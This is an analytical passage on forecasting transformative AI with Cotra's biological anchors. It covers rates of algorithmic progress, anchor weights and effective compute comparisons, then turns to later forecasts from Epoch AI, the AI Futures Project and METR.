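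Running costs can fall for reasons that don't make the first capable model cheaper to train. Chips get cheaper, and competition reduces profit margins. Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first, so a forecast of when developers can first afford a transformative model can't include savings that depend on already having one.

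The price trend also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. That is close to Ho and colleagues' figure for training. But Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence and that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs.

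Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively divides this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using chips more fully and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold. That is a halving about every 16 months, the same as Hernandez and Brown's rate, though the division is a guess.

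### What the rates do to each anchor

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed a halving every two years. Six years contain three halvings, so

1e41 ÷ 2³ ≈ 1e40 FLOP in 2026

At threefold a year, the same period gives

1e41 ÷ 3⁶ ≈ 1e38 FLOP in 2026

Cotra also limited how far each requirement could fall by 2100. The evolution anchor was allowed the largest fall, five orders of magnitude, to 1e36 FLOP. At a constant rate of progress, it would reach that limit around 2053 if the requirement halved every two years, or in mid-2030 if it fell threefold each year.

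The limits matter even more for the other anchors:

| Anchor | Median for 2020 | Halving time | 2026 at Cotra's rate | 2026 at threefold a year | Cotra's value for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 3e27 | 1e25 | 1e26 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3 years | 3e30 | 1e28 | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 years | 8e32 | 4e30 | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2 years | 4e33 | 4e31 | 3e31 |
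| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2 years | 1e37 | 1e35 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 years | 1e40 | 1e38 | 1e36 |

(The lifetime median is 1e28 here, not 1e27, because the market argument removed some of the low values.)

If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would already be below the values Cotra expected for 2100, and the genome and medium-horizon anchors would be nearly there. So anyone who adopts the faster rate also has to decide whether to keep her limits on how far the anchors can fall. Without a limit, the lifetime anchor would fall below the brain's 1e24 FLOP in 2028, which would mean networks learned more efficiently than people. That is possible, but a trend in language models is weak evidence for it.

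### Whether one rate fits every anchor

The fast rates apply most naturally to the three neural-network anchors, which assume large networks trained by gradient descent. But one of these, Cotra's long-horizon anchor, assumes trials that last years, and better text prediction may not make those trials more efficient.

Measured rates of algorithmic progress apply poorly to a literal rerun of evolution. Hernandez and Brown, Ho and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues all studied networks trained by gradient descent, so their results do not measure how fast evolutionary search is improving. Much of the recent gain in language models also came from choosing better text, and simulated animals competing to survive would have no such text to learn from. The compute needed to simulate their environment may not fall at all. Evolution strategies have improved since 2020, but one-off successes with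 language models do not establish a yearly rate.

Using a language-model rate here can also count the advantage of gradient descent twice. Suppose a forecaster lowers an estimate from 1e41 to 1e37 FLOP because gradient descent needs fewer trials than natural selection. The forecaster then divides by three for each year from 2020 to 2026, which gives about 1e34 FLOP. If the reason for this second reduction is that developers search better than evolution did, it has the same justification as the first.

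Forecasters can avoid this by putting everything researchers already had in 2020 into the starting value and using the yearly rate only for later discoveries. Gradient descent was decades old by then, so it belongs in the starting value. Once it is included, the estimate stops describing an evolutionary search and becomes much closer to the long-horizon anchor, which already combines gradient descent with evolution's slow feedback. Forecasters who keep both estimates may be giving weight to the same hypothesis twice.

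For a literal rerun of evolution, Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress halves the required compute every two years is a reasonable guess, and it makes the 2026 figure about 1e40 FLOP. The 1e38 figure is right only if evolutionary search has improved as fast as language modeling, and there is no direct evidence that it has.

A steady rate may also miss sudden changes of method. Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's approach seemed to imply that researchers could reproduce any 2021 deep-learning result with pre-deep-learning methods and about 50 times the compute. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander interprets her rate as covering ordinary progress but not such shifts. The objection is fair and resembles Hernandez and Brown's point about DQN and Go. But it doesn't help anyone choose a faster yearly rate, because such a shift could come next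 year or not for decades.

### Two comparisons of effective compute

Effective compute grows through both algorithmic progress and larger training runs. Two widely used comparisons give different figures for this growth, although both draw on the work of John Crox, who updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model in 2025. Davidson's model extends Cotra's by letting AI systems speed up AI research as they become able to do more of it.

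Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. He also lowered the requirement for automating the whole economy from 1e36 effective FLOP to 2e32, measured against the algorithms of 2022. He got the lower figure by guessing that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and extrapolating from their effective compute. Together, the changes make full automation arrive about a decade earlier.

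In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses Crox's work to compare growth of 10.7-fold a year with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. The figure 3.6 appears twice in his comparison, because it is also his updated estimate for physical compute alone. Dividing each total into its parts shows where the two comparisons differ:

| Estimate | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
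|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's default settings | about 2 | about 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Earlier forecasts, according to Alexander | about 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Alexander's updated figures | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Crox's update | about 4 | 3 | 12 |

The updated totals differ only in physical compute. Alexander's 3.6 is the product of separate estimates for spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs. Crox started from Epoch AI's direct estimate that training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, and his 12 corresponds to the lower end. He noticed that the separate estimates multiply to less than the direct one. Growth of 2.6-fold in spending and 1.35-fold in hardware efficiency gives 3.5-fold, while Epoch AI's headline figure was 4.6-fold.

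The two starting figures also differ mainly in physical compute. The 2.5 figure comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which training runs grow more slowly than in the forecasts Alexander compares.

In both comparisons, the earlier forecasts underestimated the annual rate of algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's numbers and a little over half in Crox's. Newer data would raise the growth in effective compute again. It would be 15-fold a year with threefold algorithmic progress and Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth in training compute, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives.

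Multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent, and they may not be. Byrnes imagines a world where developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only build larger transformers until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold with scale, Ho and colleagues' method would show steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had discovered anything since 2018. In the real world, some of the measured threefold gain probably also comes from larger training runs. Forecasters who expect spending on compute to level off should therefore expect algorithmic progress to slow down too.

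## Weighting the anchors and checking the forecast

The medians of the six anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who wants one set of dates has to decide how much to trust each. Cotra gave every anchor a weight and reserved 10 percent of the total weight for the possibility that developers would need more compute than any of them predicts.

### From six anchors to one forecast

Each weight is the probability that an anchor correctly describes the least compute that would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra got some of the weights by subtraction. For example, she thought there was a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be, so she gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent.

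| Anchor | Median for 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | This anchor or a cheaper one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of them | higher still | 10% | 100% |

(Epoch AI's summary swaps two of these weights, giving the short horizon 15 percent and the long one 20.)

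She thought the medium horizon most likely because shortcuts such as early feedback could plausibly shorten a horizon from months to hours or days. Shortening it to seconds or minutes seemed harder.

The evolution anchor's weight could easily have been much larger. Cotra thought someone could defend a 25 percent chance that every anchor is too low. She could also see how someone might give only a one-in-three chance to the long-horizon anchor and every anchor requiring less compute, combined. A forecaster who accepted both figures would have about 42 percent left for the evolution anchor. Cotra kept her own probability that every anchor is too low at 10 percent, partly because the evolution anchor allows for a training run almost 20 orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. She argued that even experts who doubted machine learning had rarely considered what a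 run that large might do.

To turn the weights into dates, the model estimates how likely each anchor's requirement is to be affordable by a given year, then averages the results:

P(by year t) = sum of weight × P(requirement in year t ≤ affordable compute in year t)

How much compute a developer can afford depends on the price of computation and the most the developer will spend on one training run. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years until computation was about a million times cheaper. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The amount of compute required also falls as algorithms improve.

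The combined forecast puts the chance of transformative AI at about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Strictly, these are the probabilities that developers can afford the training run by each date, and deployment could take longer. The total can't exceed 90 percent, because she gave a 10 percent chance to none of the anchors being right and counted that as no transformative AI this century.

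Averaging rival hypotheses like this has its critics. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman's main criticism, in a review from April 2020, was of the report's "ecumenical" approach. A comment on that post describes another way to combine estimates, which weights each by its precision (one divided by the square of its uncertainty). Suppose the medium-horizon anchor says 3e34 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude, and the evolution anchor says 1e41, give or take five. In exponents, the combined estimate is

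(34.5/9 + 41/25) ÷ (1/9 + 1/25) ≈ 36.2

or about 2e36 FLOP, give or take 2.6 orders of magnitude. That is narrower than either estimate, which would make sense for two independent measurements of the same thing. But the anchors are rival claims about what developers have to do. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, the evolution total isn't a noisy measurement of the same requirement. Cotra's weighted average suits rival claims better because it keeps both possibilities open, but its result depends on weights that nobody can measure.

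### Removing the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor's effect on the forecast depends on e, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year if that anchor is right. Removing the anchor and scaling up the other weights, including "none of them", changes a probability P to

(P − 0.1 × e) ÷ 0.9

Cotra's assumptions are enough for a rough estimate of e. Her starting figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar grows about 4,000-fold by 2050, to 4e20. If the largest economy produces $50 trillion a year by then, 1 percent of that is $5e11, which buys 2e32 FLOP. This is four orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's median, which falls to about 3e36 FLOP by 2050. Her distribution is very wide and extends further below the median than above it, so e might be about 20 percent. By 2100, developers could afford about 2e35 FLOP and the median is 1e36, so e might be 45 percent.

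| Version | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Evolution anchor removed, rest scaled up | 50% | 82% | about 2050 |
| Evolution's 10 percent moved to "none of them" | 45% | 74% | about 2054 |

Removing the anchor moves the median by only about two years. The late tail changes more. The chance of no transformative AI by 2100 falls from 22 to 18 percent, and the date when the forecast reaches 75 percent moves from 2085 to the late 2070s.

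Where a forecaster should move the evolution anchor's weight depends on why they reject it. If they think 1e41 FLOP is far too much, they should move the weight to anchors that require less compute, which makes the forecast earlier. If they think a rerun of evolution would need a simulated Earth or a great deal of luck, they should move the weight to "none of them", which makes it later.

### What a 10 percent weight on an upper bound means

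Cotra's 10 percent weight on the evolution anchor is the chance that every anchor requiring less compute fails and this one works. She was about 90 percent confident that evolution's compute would be enough. A forecaster who is certain that 1e41 FLOP is an upper bound should therefore reduce the weight on "none of them" to zero, but can still give the evolution anchor almost no weight.

But her estimate for the anchor isn't quite an upper bound. Its median is 1e41 FLOP, so about half of the anchor's 10 percent weight falls on requirements above what evolution used. Adding the weight she gives to "none of them" brings the chance that developers need more than 1e41 FLOP to roughly 15 percent.

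In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates, although he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. For that purpose, the anchor's weight matters less than how confident we are that its compute would be enough.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, would reduce the weight to 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. This is a good reason if the weight means what Cotra said it means, because an inefficient method is unlikely to be the working method that needs the least compute. But it is not evidence about whether 1e41 FLOP would be enough.

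Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes other inputs as well:

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% |
| Time for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
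| Model's FLOP/s compared with a brain's | 10 times | about a third |
| Median year | about 2052 | about 2036 |
| Year the forecast reaches 75% | about 2085 | about 2052 |

His median is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, but very little of the difference comes from the evolution anchor. Moving seven points of weight away from it would change the median by only a year or two. The faster algorithms and smaller model matter much more because they affect most or all of the other anchors. He also published a more aggressive version with a median of about 2032, and by December 2023 he thought even that date was too late.

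### How the forecast has held up

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet, because no AI system is transformative. If none is by 2052, the forecast will look too early. The argument that it was too late relies on other forecasts that now seem better informed, including a later one of her own.

By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. In 2026 she has mostly discussed a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research, which could come well before AI transforms the economy. In January she gave it a 10 percent chance by the end of the year. She also predicted that the best models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by then.

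In a March post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called that second forecast much too conservative. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by December. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January guess, but METR had switched to harder tasks. She kept her 10 percent estimate for full automation, which she thought much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But for the first time, she saw no solid trend that would rule out full automation soon.

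Cotra's latest published view, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is more urgent. She responds to an investigation by METR, where she now works, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. She concludes that the company has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. This projection is conditional, so it isn't a new median to set beside 2050 and 2040.

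### Whether the choice of anchor mattered

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, and that the anchors mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates. Alexander adds that Tom Davidson's version of the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030 when John Crox put newer data into it.

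A simplified calculation shows how far this is right. Start from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and let effective compute grow at a constant rate, either the 3.6-fold a year that Alexander gives for the earlier forecasts or his updated 10.7-fold. The year in which it reaches a requirement R is

2020 + log(R ÷ 3e23) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold | Year reached at 10.7-fold |
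|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates don't account for any limit on spending, and they apply progress in language models to the evolution anchor, which may not be appropriate. But they support Alexander's point about growth. The faster rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by nine years, while removing the evolution anchor from Cotra's average moved the median by two years. Faster growth also makes the anchors matter less, because each extra order of magnitude takes about one year to reach instead of nearly two.

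The choice still matters to anyone who believes one particular anchor. Even at the faster rate, the lifetime and evolution anchors give dates 13 years apart. The anchors offset each other only because Cotra put similar weight on those on either side of the middle.

A better date also doesn't confirm the compute requirement behind it. In this calculation, 3e34 FLOP with 10.7-fold growth and 3e29 FLOP with 3.6-fold growth both give 2031. Forecasters can now measure growth, but nobody has observed how much compute transformative AI takes. Crox also lowered the requirement for automating the whole economy by nearly four orders of magnitude, so faster growth may not be the only reason for his earlier dates. The 2030 result agrees with what Alexander calls "the current vibes", but those are also forecasts.

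Events so far give at most a lower limit on the compute needed. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the largest known training run counts as about 7e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is 70 times the lifetime anchor's median, and the resulting model has not yet transformed the economy. At the rates Cotra assumed, the same run counts as less than the median of 1e28 FLOP, so the lifetime anchor would not yet have failed. A model might also be capable enough already but need years to transform the economy.

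According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough growth in compute even a simulation of all animal evolution eventually becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist also noted that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. Alexander rejects the point about Moore's law but accepts the broader one, that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak guesses.

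Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030. A spreadsheet that gives 2030 or 2052 depending on who fills it in is useful for finding out where people disagree, but its forecasts are no more reliable than their guesses. Hobbhahn noted a related flaw in how the model treats the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as single fixed numbers. Giving each a range would have widened the forecast and made early dates look less unlikely.

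### Forecasts that use less biology

Several later methods rely less on brains and evolution, or not at all. Each still needs some threshold that AI has to reach.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces the anchor with a test of imitation. It asks how much compute would train a model whose writing a judge can't tell from a person's over a long document. The gap between a model's error L and the floor E in the Chinchilla scaling law measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. To reach odds of 10 to 1, a judge needs about

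tokens = s × ln(10) ÷ (L − E)

where s is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The Chinchilla model itself, which took about 6e23 FLOP to train, has a gap of about 0.25. An ideal judge would need 9 tokens, and a human with s = 50 would need about 460.

If the target is 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the gap has to shrink 22-fold. The gap falls as compute to the power of −0.154, so this takes about 5e8 times as much compute, for a total of about 3e32 FLOP. The total is about 1e26 FLOP if s is 500 and about 1e39 if s is 5. The method needs no estimate of the brain's computation, but a hundredfold uncertainty about human judges produces a range as wide as the one between Cotra's anchors. The method also assumes that a model able to imitate an expert's writing can do the expert's work. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, since a model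 might do the work without imitating anyone so well.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, keeps more of Cotra's approach. It still starts with the effective compute needed to automate all work, then assumes that smaller amounts automate a share of tasks. Automation raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research. Investment therefore depends on what AI can earn, whereas Cotra assumed fixed growth in spending. GATE also adds assumptions about how quickly automation spreads from the easiest tasks to the hardest, and about how investors behave. With its median settings, it predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, but that date depends on a compute requirement that is still a guess.

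The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project updated in December 2025, uses no biological anchors. It estimates the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December version did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, then modeled how automated coding and better research judgment would speed up further progress.

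Its main new assumption was a time horizon at which coding counts as automated. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long that horizon should be, or whether any finite length is right. They also noted strong disagreement about whether the trend will speed up as compute grows. They added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

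The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which he considered about the lowest plausible value, it would take about 45 months and the date would be the spring of 2030. A very weak estimate of present uplift therefore changes the answer by only two years, which is a real advantage over methods where a guess can move the requirement by ten orders of magnitude. The price is that the method depends heavily on surveys of engineers, who may overestimate how much AI helps them, and on recent growth continuing.

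All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo put even odds on a "Superhuman AI Researcher" arriving before 2029. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the milestone would probably be reached in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed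 down.

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also updated strongly towards shorter timelines. But all of this evidence comes from research at one company, where software engineers can use new tools immediately. A forecast of transformative AI in Cotra's sense also needs an assumption about how quickly automated research would change the rest of the economy.
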